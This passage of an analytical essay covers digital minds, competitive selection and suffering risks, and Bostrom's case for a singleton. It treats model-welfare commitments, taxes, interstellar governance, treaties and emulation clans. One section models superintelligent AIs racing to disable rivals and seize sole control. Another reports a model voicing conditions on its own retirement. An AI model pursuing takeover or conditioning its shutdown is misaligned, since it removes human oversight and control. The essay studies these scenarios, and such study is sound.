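A critic objected, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claim that each digital mind might gain more from resources than a human would with the claim that digital minds as a group might outweigh humans because there are so many of them. Large numbers alone are enough for an s-risk, since 10^19 minds with ordinary capacities for pain would together suffer more than all the beings in Earth's history.

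These concerns apply only if minds that do commercial work are conscious. *Digital Minds*, an essay on open research questions, says that the designs that give rise to consciousness may have little commercial value, in which case companies would have little reason to build them. But some leading AI researchers have tried to make systems more capable by copying features that certain theories associate with consciousness. If that approach worked, the number of conscious minds could grow very quickly.

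### What AI companies have said

Some developers have begun to treat the welfare of their models as an open question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that define a trained model, so the company could use them to run it again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired that model on 5 January 2026, and that it was the first to go through the full process. The update lists the welfare of models among the possible downsides of retirement.

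AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that Anthropic rewrote the document setting out how Claude should behave in January 2026, and that the new version expresses uncertainty about whether Claude has any consciousness or moral status. It adds that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following month included a welfare assessment. In interviews summarized in *Model Welfare*, the later Claude Mythos Preview said that retirement was acceptable if Anthropic archived its weights instead of deleting them. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model feels, if it feels anything, because training shapes what it says about itself.

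When Anthropic made its commitments, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Rivals may have adopted similar policies since.

None of these sources shows whether competition has weakened or strengthened such practices. Anthropic says it retires old models because of cost and complexity, and the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. It has therefore promised to store the weights, which is cheaper, rather than keep every model in service. One would expect this of a company under pressure from rivals, but a company with no rivals and a limited budget might well do the same. Customers may push Anthropic to keep models available, since it says that retirement has downsides for people who value a particular model, and some of them might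 pay to keep that model running whether or not it has any welfare.

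## The case for a single world authority

A rule that makes every company pay for its workers' welfare protects the companies that look after their workers, but only where it is enforced. British law kept sow stalls off British farms but could not keep out pork from stalls abroad. Bostrom's argument for a singleton, a single world authority, extends this problem to the whole future. If competition would by default remove what people value, some authority has to change the terms of competition, but it will fall behind any rival that doesn't.

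### Prevention or new terms

Bostrom sees only two ways to preserve eudaemonic agents when other types are fitter. People could prevent the fitter types from arising, or change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents spread just as well.

Prevention alone cannot work because perfectly copied minds still change as they learn or share components, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. He therefore treats prevention as a supplement, for cases where the danger is clear and a ban has few downsides, such as powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

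Laws and customs already help to decide who thrives, so changing the conditions is less strange than it sounds. Bostrom does not want to favour eudaemonic agents everywhere, because robots that feel nothing could be useful to minds that do feel, though they might leave those minds with a smaller share of a larger total. If such robots raised output from 100 to 1,000 and kept 80% of it, eudaemonic agents would have 200 instead of 100. In his view, only agents that reduce the total held by eudaemonic types are a threat. Someone who fears vast suffering would need to add the condition that the useful robots really do feel nothing, or at least don't suffer.

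He also prefers a tax to a ban. Outsourcing parts of one's mind is by assumption the most efficient way to do many jobs, so banning it would be very wasteful. If an authority taxed outsourcing and subsidised eudaemonic minds, people would still outsource the jobs where it saved the most. The authority could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to remain competitive.

### Why a free market would not be enough

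People who value friendship and play can pay for them out of their own income, as they do for holidays now. No government taxes investment just to make people take holidays. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that private spending would be enough.

Property rights may fail to protect eudaemonic agents, since powerful growth-maximisers could rob them. Each side could steal from the other, but he expects the more productive side to gain overall.

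Eudaemonic agents may also lose their values over time. If 1% of them, or of their children, turned into growth-maximisers in each generation and nobody changed in the other direction, only about 13% of the original group's line would still be eudaemonic after 200 generations, even if both types multiplied equally fast. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" as one defence. Before altering its own mind, an agent would give a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, the power to undo the change if its earlier self would not have approved. A copy might judge this well, but the pact would protect only the agents who sign it.

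The third reason is that the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they pay for it. Suppose that a million people want such agents to exist in the distant future, and that each pound in a conservation fund is worth a thousandth of a penny to each of them. Each pound then creates £10 of value in total, and if everyone gave a pound, each person would get £10 of value. But nobody has a selfish reason to give, because donors get back almost nothing from their own pound.

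This reason has limited force for agents who enjoy play and friendship, because they already have a private motive to preserve these things. It applies more strongly to preventing suffering in others. A person may be sorry that digital workers across the galaxy are miserable and still spend nothing on helping them, because one person's money would make so little difference.

### A tax with and without rivals

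Suppose a country contains two groups, each producing 100 units a year. One, the eudaemonic group, spends 20% of its output on welfare and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests everything. The government taxes the other group at 10% and gives the money to the eudaemonic group, which reinvests it.

| | Output | Spent on welfare | Tax or subsidy | Reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eudaemonic group | 100 | 20 | +10 | 90 |
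| Growth-maximising group | 100 | 0 | −10 | 90 |
| Whole country | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Untaxed rival country | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

If an economy that reinvests everything grows by 5% a year, the two groups would grow at 4% and 5% without the tax. With it, both grow at 4.5%, and neither gains on the other. (If the eudaemonic group also spent a fifth of its subsidy on welfare, the tax would have to be 11.1%, and both groups would grow at about 4.4%.)

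The rival country still grows at 5%. If the two countries start at the same size, the taxing country's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 1% in about 920 years. Selection now acts between countries instead of between groups within one country.

The tax does not lower the country's growth at first, since the two groups together also reinvested 180 units before it was introduced, but it keeps growth at that level. Without the tax, the growth-maximisers would slowly crowd out the eudaemonic group, and the country's growth would rise towards 5%. The country gives up that extra growth to protect the eudaemonic group. It can scrap the policy, accept its decline, or hope to have no rivals. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep such a policy for good.

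The urgency depends on how much the eudaemonic group spends on welfare and how fast the economy grows. If the group spent 1% of its output on welfare instead of 20%, the country's decline from half to 1% would take more than 18,000 years. In an economy that doubled every month, the original 20% would bring the same decline in about five and a half years, which fits Bostrom's warning that the long run could be short for emulations. The conclusion also assumes that welfare spending does nothing for growth and that rivals never adopt the policy themselves. The EU eventually adopted most of Britain's rules on sow stalls, so rivals can adopt a policy even when the pioneer is losing ground.

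### How little a singleton need be

The case for a world authority requires far less than a vast bureaucracy. Bostrom says a singleton must control taxes and the allocation of territory, among other things, but a democratic world government could do that and otherwise leave its people's lives almost undisturbed. It could also allow new ways of living, because it could step in later if one threatened its constitution.

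The most minimal form of singleton Bostrom mentions is a moral code that enforces itself. It would have to require people to punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. If everyone refused to trade with a company that ran miserable minds, and with anyone who still traded with it, the company would have no customers even if there were no government. The code is fragile while it has few followers, since refusing to trade then hurts the follower more than the offender. It also works only if people can see what others are doing. Bostrom thinks better surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton form, as could political initiatives, especially after a series of disasters that showed the drawbacks of a divided world.

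He adds that human cooperation has tended to grow in scale over history, and that a singleton would be the logical end of that trend. This is weak support, because the number of independent powers can rise for decades even as trade and communication expand. The United Nations had 51 member states in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up.

### Keeping the law across interstellar distances

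Torres (2018) argued in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, an article in the magazine Nautilus, that no authority could govern a settled galaxy. Settlers on different worlds would evolve apart, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop separate cultures, until some could no longer understand others or even be sure that the others were conscious. Without trust, each people would arm itself, and its neighbours would see this as preparation for an attack and arm themselves too. Specialists in international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

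Within a country, citizens escape the dilemma by giving one power a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called this power the Leviathan. Torres doubts that it could work between stars. The planet Gliese 581 d is 20.4 light years away. If settlers there broke the law, Earth would hear about it 20 years later, and a force travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 82 years to arrive. Torres also expects deterrence to fail, because a victim with billions of possible enemies might not know whom to strike back at. Torres therefore concluded that settlement should be delayed, and wrote in a journal article that "the longer the delay, the better" (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, 2018). Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* inspired Torres's article. According to Crawford's *Brightening the Skies*, Deudney also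 argues that expansion into space would pose unacceptable risks, particularly wars between planets.

Based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, reports a rough estimate that a government can control territory if messages take up to about three months to arrive and an army up to about six. Gottlieb concludes that the governable region extends about six light months from its centre, although the limit on messages alone would make it three. Mars is well within both distances, and the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, is far outside them.

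Fast minds would shrink the region further. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human experiences three months in a little over two hours. In that time light travels from the Sun to somewhere between Saturn and Uranus, so by the historical standard a government of such emulations could not hold even the whole solar system.

Bostrom proposes that a singleton build a basic desire to obey its laws into every colonist it sends out, instead of responding to crimes after they happen. One law would require colonists to give their descendants the same desire, and another would require stricter checks on that desire as technology improved. Similarly, Forethought's *A Nightwatchman on Every Probe* says that distance makes it far harder for a central power to punish violations afterwards, and its title suggests an enforcer that travels with each probe.

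Torres's argument therefore does not refute Bostrom's proposal, but the proposal requires extreme reliability. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) estimates that settling every reachable galaxy would take between a billion and a trillion probes. With a billion probes and a one-in-a-million chance that each goes wrong, about a thousand would defect. If each took over only its target galaxy, the singleton would lose about one part in a million of its territory. Someone who mainly wanted to preserve value could accept that loss, but a single galaxy of 100 billion stars could support 10^36 minds at the density that Sotala and Gloor cite, so even one defector could cause an s-risk.

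Bostrom hopes that improving checks would make the chance of defection in each generation approach zero, but that chance must fall quickly. If it starts at 1% and halves each generation, a lineage has about a 2% chance of ever defecting. If it instead falls as 1% divided by the generation number, the chance that the lineage has defected reaches about 15% after 10 million generations and keeps rising towards certainty.

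A singleton could also postpone settlement until it could guarantee its colonists' loyalty. Bostrom and Torres recommend this same delay for different reasons. The delay requires an authority that can already stop everyone else from leaving. In *Risks of space colonization*, Kovic (2021) argues that anyone who gives extra weight to suffering should want work on governing space settlement to start now, but doubts that meaningful rules will exist in time because governments have made so little progress on them in recent decades.

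### Ćirković's reply to Torres

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who also wrote *Against the Empire*, rejects Torres's prediction of endless war. He argues that aggression and the defence of territory come from natural selection. Minds that no longer reproduce biologically would lose these drives, so Hobbes's account of human conflict would not apply to them. He thinks anyone who expects other causes of war to dominate must show why.

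This is the weakest part of the reply, because natural selection can also act on copied software, as Hanson and Bostrom both argue. Ćirković relies on this himself later in the paper, when he says that a machine bent on making spaceships would easily defeat one bent on making paperclips, and would then fill the universe with descendants that share its values. Those descendants would inherit a strong urge to expand even if they had no biological drives.

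Ćirković is more persuasive about war between stars. Attackers would have to carry everything they needed across light years, while defenders would have better information and supplies close at hand. Desperate defenders could also destroy whatever the attackers had come to take, and the attackers could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. Torres had imagined weapons that destroy galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least tens of millions of years and as much energy as would be released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. Torres also mentions much smaller weapons, such as redirected asteroids, which would be enough to destroy a settlement.

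Strong defences would reduce the need for an authority to keep the peace, but they would also make a breakaway colony very hard to recapture. A singleton would then depend even more on having built its colonists correctly.

Ćirković also thinks that Torres treats all distances alike. He considers delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer than they do now. He thinks only delays of thousands of years or more would have at least some of the effects Torres predicts. The historical estimate that Gottlieb reports does not support the comparison with ancient empires, since it puts the limit on delays at months. Longer lives might extend that limit, but not for minds that also think faster.

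### Pressures from inside and outside

A singleton has no external rivals to select against its policies, but it still contains competing groups. In the tax example, the growth-maximisers pay 10 units a year for ever and would gain by abolishing the tax, so the government must defeat every attempt to abolish it. If the risk of losing were one in 10,000 each year, the tax would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. Carlsmith raises the same worry more generally. Selection works on firms, institutions and ideas as well as individuals, and he asks whether an authority would have to shut down all of it and what that would mean. The authority would also have to foresee internal conflicts and changes in its surroundings, without stopping people from learning and growing.

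The tax also creates a new kind of competition. If the authority subsidises eudaemonic minds, any agent that can pass for one receives money. Selection would favour whatever satisfied the tax inspectors at the least cost, which might be a machine that imitates a eudaemonic mind but feels nothing. A tax on suffering would have the same weakness, because owners could find it cheaper to teach their workers to hide pain than to relieve it. The scheme needs a reliable test of whether a mind is conscious and what it feels, which does not yet exist.

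Bostrom's argument assumes that no aliens are within reach. Any aliens would be rivals outside the singleton's control, and to them it would be just another local power. Carlsmith told a questioner that a civilisation which had restrained its own competitiveness would lose to mature power-maximising aliens or get caught in an arms race with them. He guesses that there are none, because life may be extremely rare. Ćirković thinks it would be strange to bet the long-term future on an unsettled question in astrobiology.

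How much aliens matter depends on whether they could conquer territory or only settle it first. In the frontier example, colonists who grew at 0.9 of their rivals' rate, as the taxing country did, advanced almost 1% more slowly. Suppose aliens set out from a billion light years away at the same time as humans and travel 1% faster. The two waves would meet about 497.5 million light years from Earth instead of 500 million, so the singleton would lose a strip 2.5 million light years deep. That loss is trivial compared with what the Eudaimonians lost through the same 1% difference when Locusts started only 10 light years away. A singleton that spent heavily on welfare could therefore keep nearly all its share, as long as distant rivals could not take it by force.

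### Oppression and stagnation

Bostrom concedes that a singleton could increase other risks, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. The power to prevent every threat to its supremacy, which lets a singleton stop selection, would also let it prevent its own people from removing it, and they would have no foreign country to flee to or ask for help. He says that even if a singleton turns out to be the only way to avoid catastrophe, which policies to promote now is a separate question.

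Even a singleton would prevent vast suffering only if it wanted to. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik gives roughly a 70% probability that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. This figure is a personal judgement that ignores happiness and any compromises between factions. Humans could send "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild creatures on other planets, but settlers might also spread wild animals to worlds that have none. Putting one human government in charge of settlement would remove the pressure of rivals, but it would not make anyone care about these animals.

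Ćirković thinks the dangers of central control outweigh those of diversity. He argues that the worst atrocities in history, such as wars of religion, genocides and Stalin's purges, came from attempts to impose uniformity. He adds that if differences between peoples inevitably led to war, they would do so on Earth too, where enemies are much closer, and Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing those differences here. In a footnote he says that much of this might apply to Bostrom's singleton, whose moral aspects he thinks nobody has studied enough.

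The criticism applies more to some singletons than others. One that taxed outsourcing and otherwise left people alone would suppress very little, while one that wrote obedience into every mind it created would be much more intrusive. Bostrom proposes both, and the second, which he suggests for interstellar distances, is harder to defend.

Carlsmith lists restraints that could stop agents with bad values from winning, including bans on creating locust-like agents and limits on reproduction, space settlement, technical progress and military power. He finds these frightening, and compares the rulers who would impose them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. He points out that people who call for control usually picture their favourite version, but might get a totalitarian one, or an incompetent one that ended discovery and behaved like a lazy monopoly.

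Carlsmith still believes that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against agents with locust-like values, who cannot be bargained with. An audience member said this sounded like the targeted limits that liberal democracies already place on capitalism. Carlsmith agreed that his view was not far from that and said the right answer might be rather boring. Banning a few kinds of agent would take less power than permanently taxing everyone who grows faster than eudaemonic people do, but someone would still have to watch everyone able to build such an agent.

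### Would several powers be safer?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that humans would probably be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. They imagine that each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. Humans would then have a 10% chance of a good outcome if one AI took over, but if a large population of AIs shared power, about 10% of them would be on humanity's side. Humans could gain further influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

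If each AI has an independent 10% chance of being friendly, the expected share of power in friendly hands is 10% whether there is one AI or several, but the result varies less with several. With 10 AIs there is a 65% chance that at least one is friendly, and with 50 it is more than 99%. That difference matters a great deal if humans need only one strong ally to survive. The argument fails if conflict never ends, because humans could then die as bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that persistent war might make it better to gamble on a single AI, but on balance they prefer several.

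They also model which outcome is likely. The first AI to become powerful enough will want to disable its rivals before they can resist. Let *A* be the time it needs to prepare an attack, *D* the time a rival needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the rival's delay in getting started. One AI ends up alone if

A < L + D

In the model, a single winner is almost certain if the rival is 60 days behind, an attack takes six days and a defence takes three. The chance is only about 0.3% if the rival is 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, with a defence still taking three. A single winner also becomes less likely when there are many AIs and none knows whether it is ahead, because each then has more reason to defend itself than to attack. A singleton that arose this way would have little to do with Bostrom's hopes, because the winner would be the AI that attacked first, and nothing in the race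 would select for concern about anyone's welfare.

The ten-percent example compares the two worlds at one moment, but Bostrom is concerned with what happens afterwards. If friendly AIs spent some of their resources on looking after humans and grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the rest, their share would fall from 10% to 1% in about 240 years. Humans might then survive the arrival of superintelligence but later lose their allies to the competitive selection that a singleton is supposed to stop.

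Dividing power among many AIs could also make vast suffering more likely. Suppose that 5% of AIs would run vast numbers of miserable minds if they had the resources. A single AI in control of everything would have a 5% chance of doing so. Among 50 independent AIs, each controlling a fiftieth of the resources, the chance that at least one would do so is 92%. The expected amount of suffering is the same in both cases, but if the universe is large enough for a fiftieth of it to hold an astronomical number of minds, dividing power makes suffering on a vast scale very likely unless the other AIs can stop it.

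## Ways out without a single world authority

If several AIs or states share power, they can stop one member from running miserable minds only if they can act together. Bostrom would call any arrangement that reliably let them do this a singleton, even if nobody was in charge of it. His conclusion that only a singleton could control evolution is therefore easier to accept than it sounds, but it doesn't show that a single world authority is needed.

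### The weak claim and the strong claim

Bostrom's argument supports the claim that escaping competitive selection requires some stable form of coordination among the highest powers, but not the stronger claim that it requires a single governing authority. A rule to protect welfare has to bind rival countries too, but a treaty might bind them as effectively as a government could.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a self-enforcing treaty, as long as the treaty settled matters such as taxes and territory and its members could defeat any challenger. He already counts a self-enforcing moral code, and a world in which all advanced cultures have come to hold the same basic values. He writes that singletons have in common the ability to solve global coordination problems, so it is almost true by definition that only a singleton can solve this one.

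The strong claim doesn't follow. Establishing it would require showing that treaties, alliances and customs all break down in conditions where a government would last. Governments may not last either. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny part of the time the Earth has left to support life.

Even the weak claim has an exception. If every power could hold its territory cheaply against all rivals, each could live as it liked and there would be nothing to coordinate. Assadi therefore lists a strong defensive advantage as a separate way out, next to world government and multilateral coordination. The three together set a minimum for the chance that competition will decide the future:

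P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability assumes that the ways out before it have failed and that humanity survives. Assadi gives no figures, but someone who put all three probabilities at 70% would have to accept a chance of at least 34%. Getting the minimum below 1% would take 99% confidence in one of the ways out, or about 79% confidence in each. The formula also assumes no fourth way out.

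### Territory that rivals cannot take

For thousands of years, farmers could not reach the hunter-gatherers on the most remote islands. Assadi suggests that the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean may have kept their way of life for this reason. Distance protected these islanders as well as an unbeatable defence would have, but only until ships could cross it.

In space, a group might compete hard at first, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do, and then live as it prefers once nobody could dislodge it. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, after which no rival could arrive from another one. Assadi doubts whether people would give up consumption now for a benefit so far away.

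How long a defensive advantage lasts depends on how fast rivals grow. If taking territory costs ten times as much as holding it, a power that puts everything into defence is safe until an attacker is ten times richer. A rival that started level and grew one percentage point a year faster would reach that point in 230 years. If the ratio were a million to one, it would take about 1,400 years. A fixed advantage therefore only delays the point at which a faster-growing rival could win. The advantage could become permanent once everyone had run out of room to grow, or if distance prevented an attacker from using most of its wealth in any one place.

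A secure border also does not stop competition behind it, so each power would still have to control selection among its own firms and citizens, as Bostrom's singleton would on a larger scale. Borders that nobody can cross could let a kind civilisation live in peace beside a cruel one, but they would also prevent it from rescuing the cruel one's victims, which is a particular drawback for anyone who fears vast suffering.

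### Whether war in space favours the defender

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2026) asks how much a civilisation with friendly AIs should worry about hostile aliens or rogue AIs in other galaxies. He thinks defenders mostly have the advantage.

*Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives one argument for that view. Like the seeds in Hanson's race, invaders must carry braking fuel and spend energy accelerating it. To land one tonne, even a perfect rocket would need a total mass of 4.4 tonnes when it started braking from 90% of the speed of light, or 14 tonnes from 99%. A projectile that never brakes can hit its target with its whole mass.

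Conquest may therefore take a lot of resources even if destruction still takes fairly few. An attacker could bombard first, then send settlers at whatever speed its resources allowed to take what was left. The defender's advantage then depends on surviving the bombardment.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a physics review of Millidge's essay, describes several ways to do that. A civilisation could spread itself over billions of small habitats on random orbits, so that no single target was worth much. It could also fire lasers at an incoming projectile, boiling material off its surface to push it sideways. The review gives a defender about 4,000 seconds to do this when a projectile crosses the last light-hour at 0.9c, but that is the projectile's flight time. Light takes 3,600 seconds to cover the same distance, so sensors at the target would detect the projectile only 400 seconds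 before it struck. Getting 4,000 seconds of warning would require sensors ten light-hours out, or about 110 light-hours out for a projectile travelling at 0.99c.

The review concludes that Millidge's main claim may hold even though several steps in his argument for it fail. For example, he proposed sheltering habitats behind a giant black hole, but a black hole's gravity focuses passing light. He warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about details.

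Near Earth, attackers may have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that they do in today's military rivalry in space, because of progress in weapons, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects. Both views could be right, since satellites around one planet are much easier to reach than settlements around another star. But a power that lost a war near Earth would never benefit from the protection of interstellar distance.

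Carlsmith says he often meets people who are surprisingly confident that war in space would favour defenders. Much confidence seems hard to justify, since nobody has fought such a war or built most of the weapons involved. The commenter on his talk who put the chance at about 80% also raised the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If someone with few resources could trigger it, defending borders would not help, and safety would require preventing it everywhere.

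### Treaties that both sides can check

Powers that can't ignore each other might still agree to hold back. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, treats war as a failure to strike a bargain that both sides would have preferred. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory, they could divide it 60 to 40 and avoid the losses of fighting. Such a bargain can fail because each side hides its strength, or because the favoured country, now stronger, may come back for the rest.

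Technology could help with both problems. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing anything else, might one day let a country prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without showing where they are. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed making promises credible by having countries that join a climate treaty hand over large deposits, which they would lose if they broke it. Assadi thinks peace treaties could use the same method. If cheating gains a country 20 and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit must exceed 40 to deter it. But no deposit would deter a country that expected to win everything, including the deposit, in a surprise attack.

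Rivals could also build "treaty bots" together, robots that would enforce an agreement even if their makers turned against it. Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard that could be. Contestants wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert readers but would certify fake warheads as real, so that a country could claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program changed how many bytes of a measurement it analysed, and it accepted objects containing very little nuclear material. Using a programming language that allows formal proofs of what a program does might have prevented the trick, but the two sides could still have misunderstood what the program was meant to do.

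Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because if future AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about one another's behaviour from code than we learn about ours from a brain scan.

Treaties work best against dangers that develop slowly. A country that secretly grew one percentage point a year faster than it had promised would be only about 10% ahead after ten years, which gives inspectors a decade to notice. In an economy that doubled every month, a country that cheated by growing a tenth faster than the rest would be 10% ahead in about six weeks.

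Treaties also depend on what the parties want. Assadi notes that rich people may find it easier to compromise, because each extra pound matters less to them. Suppose a war offers even odds of doubling one's wealth or losing half of it. For someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, the two outcomes balance, so any further cost makes peace the better choice. An agent that values every unit of wealth equally sees an average gain of 25% and prefers to fight. Assadi cautions that human attitudes to wealth may change, and selection gives a reason to expect this, since agents who never feel they have enough will keep accumulating. Locusts are the extreme case, and a treaty could probably get them to agree to a border at most.

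### Alliances that nobody can leave

Unlike ordinary alliances, the verifiable, permanent alliances that Bostrom describes would not shift as their members' interests change. He thinks that in a general war over resources, each coalition might contain a mixture of eudaemonic and other agents.

Suppose two coalitions each have 45% of all military strength, and eudaemonic agents outside both coalitions have the other 10%. Whichever side these agents join will lead by 55 to 45, so both coalitions have reason to offer them good terms. If the coalitions had 70% and 20%, the stronger one would hardly need them.

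Bostrom considers this route wasteful and risky. The war would destroy resources and lives, and his optimism depends on nobody using a weapon that kills everyone. Permanent loyalty is also dangerous because members who objected could not leave if the alliance later turned cruel.

He adds that the victorious alliance would in effect be a global regime, and so a kind of singleton. To last, it would have to stop competition among its members from overturning it. It might have much the same powers as a world government, despite its different origins.

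### Clans of identical copies

Copying offers another source of loyalty. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a clan could use copies much like Hanson's spurs, each made from a worker's saved state at its most alert and deleted after one short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. It would also keep the clan's values stable, because the clan could test one saved version thoroughly and replace each copy before experience changed what it valued.

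Clans could act as treaty inspectors. Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other, each run by copies from a different clan. Teams with members from both clans would inspect each territory, and every member could raise the alarm independently. Inspectors could send only short public messages, to prevent coded leaks. Regularly resetting them to an earlier saved version would erase any secrets they had learned. A state could then admit inspectors without helping its enemies plan an attack. Repeating the scheme on a larger scale could join many clans into a singleton.

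Until then, clans might intensify the competition. Emulations that object to deletion would earn less and could lose their hardware to clans that outbid them. Clans might also be more willing to go to war, because the threat of retaliation would deter them less. In Shulman's example, a first strike would destroy the enemy, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's people. Individuals who care about their own survival would see this as a 90% chance of death, while a clan might see it as a temporary loss of numbers that it could recover in fewer than four doublings.

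The scheme carries other risks of suffering. Shulman expects clans to improve their members by putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training and by altering the software itself. He thinks most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and the clan would delete the failures. A clan could also post one police officer for every other resident, which could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

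In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson disagreed about how large clans of copies could grow. He pointed out that successful organisms and firms enforce shared values on a small scale, but species and nations do this much less. Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so parts of a large system that adapt to different work may develop different values. If every copy stays close to one original, the clan loses the skills its specialists would have gained. He concluded that clans might grow somewhat larger than today's organisations but probably not to the size of the world.

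Clans could grow into the kind of power they were supposed to replace if Shulman is right, but if Hanson is right, they would remain competitors and something else would have to restrain them. Inspection teams could be useful in either case, because they need only a few copies whose values both sides can check.

### Secure property

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could bring most of the gains from cooperation at a lower cost than shared values. Emulations could agree to their terms of life before they were created, including a fixed starting stock of resources and an end to their lives when they could no longer pay for hardware. Owners might not need an unpaid enforcer if they defended one another's claims because each expected the same in return.

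Bostrom recognises that strict property rights protect only what eudaemonic agents already own and whatever new territory they can claim before faster rivals do. To protect more than that, the powers would have to divide up the unclaimed resources in advance and then respect the division.

Property rights also allow the Malthusian outcome, even when contracts are honest. They mainly protect owners, so they do nothing for a mind that someone else owns, and a rule against interfering with other people's property would forbid outsiders to rescue it. Secure property could therefore prevent one kind of competitive ruin while making vast suffering harder to stop, unless the law also limited what owners could do to minds.

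### What fishing villages can teach

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people often look after shared resources without state control or private ownership. Assadi describes one of her cases, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, spaced so that boats did not interfere with one another. They drew lots for starting places, and each boat moved along one spot a day. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have managed common land in similar ways for centuries. States without a common ruler have also agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

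Ostrom found that lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tend to share features that include clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, users who help make the rules, effective monitoring, penalties that start small, and cheap ways to settle disputes. The race to colonize space that Hanson describes would lack most of these features.

- **Boundaries.** Alanya had a fixed set of spots and a closed list of users, whereas the frontier keeps moving and new colonists keep setting out.
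- **Monitoring.** A fisher who found another boat in the day's spot would know at once who had broken the rules. News of an offence between stars takes years to arrive, and the offender may follow close behind it.
- **Small penalties.** A warning works on a neighbour who will be there tomorrow. A colony that has already used up an oasis and launched its seeds has little left to lose.
- **Cheap settlement of disputes.** For minds running a thousand times faster than ours, a message to the nearest star and back would take more than 8,000 subjective years.

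A moving frontier also removes the rotation that made the Alanya system fair. Boats there take turns at the good fishing spots, but settlers can't take turns being first to reach an oasis. Cooperation could be easier behind the front, where settlers might have the same neighbours for millions of years, although the delays would remain.

The comparison is also limited because Alanya's fishers protected the fish in order to go on catching them. In an economy that runs on suffering minds, those minds are in the position of the fish, and rules made by their users would protect them only if some of the users cared about them.

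### When civilisations meet

In a footnote, Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem returns every time civilisations from different planets meet, but leaves it aside to keep the paper's scope manageable. This point applies to a singleton as much as to the alternatives, though Bostrom notes that several singletons could exist too far apart to affect one another.

The risk therefore grows with the number of meetings. If each had a 90% chance of leading to a lasting arrangement, and a failure could never be undone, the chance that ten meetings all went well would be 35%. Treaties would be especially hard to make with strangers, because neither side would know how the other's minds worked or have any record of its past promises. A defensive advantage would need no new agreement, but it would hold only if the newcomers' weapons were no better than those the defenders had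 prepared for.

The table compares the alternatives by how much central power they need and whom they restrain.

| Alternative | Central power needed | Restrains willing partners? | Restrains locusts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence-dominant territory | None between powers, but firm control within each | No, though they have less need to compete | Keeps them out, but not from harming minds at home |
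| Verified treaty | Shared inspectors and penalties | Yes, if cheating shows in time | At most by a border |
| Permanent alliance | A common regime for all members | Yes | Only if the alliance can defeat or contain them |
| Clans of copies | Strong control within each clan | Within a clan, and between clans with joint inspectors | Only if the clans can police everyone |
| Secure property | A court, or owners who defend one another's claims | Yes, against theft | Only on owned territory, and only with an enforcer they cannot defeat |
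| Self-governed commons | Little, since users do the policing | Yes, among lasting neighbours | No, unless the users can shut them out |
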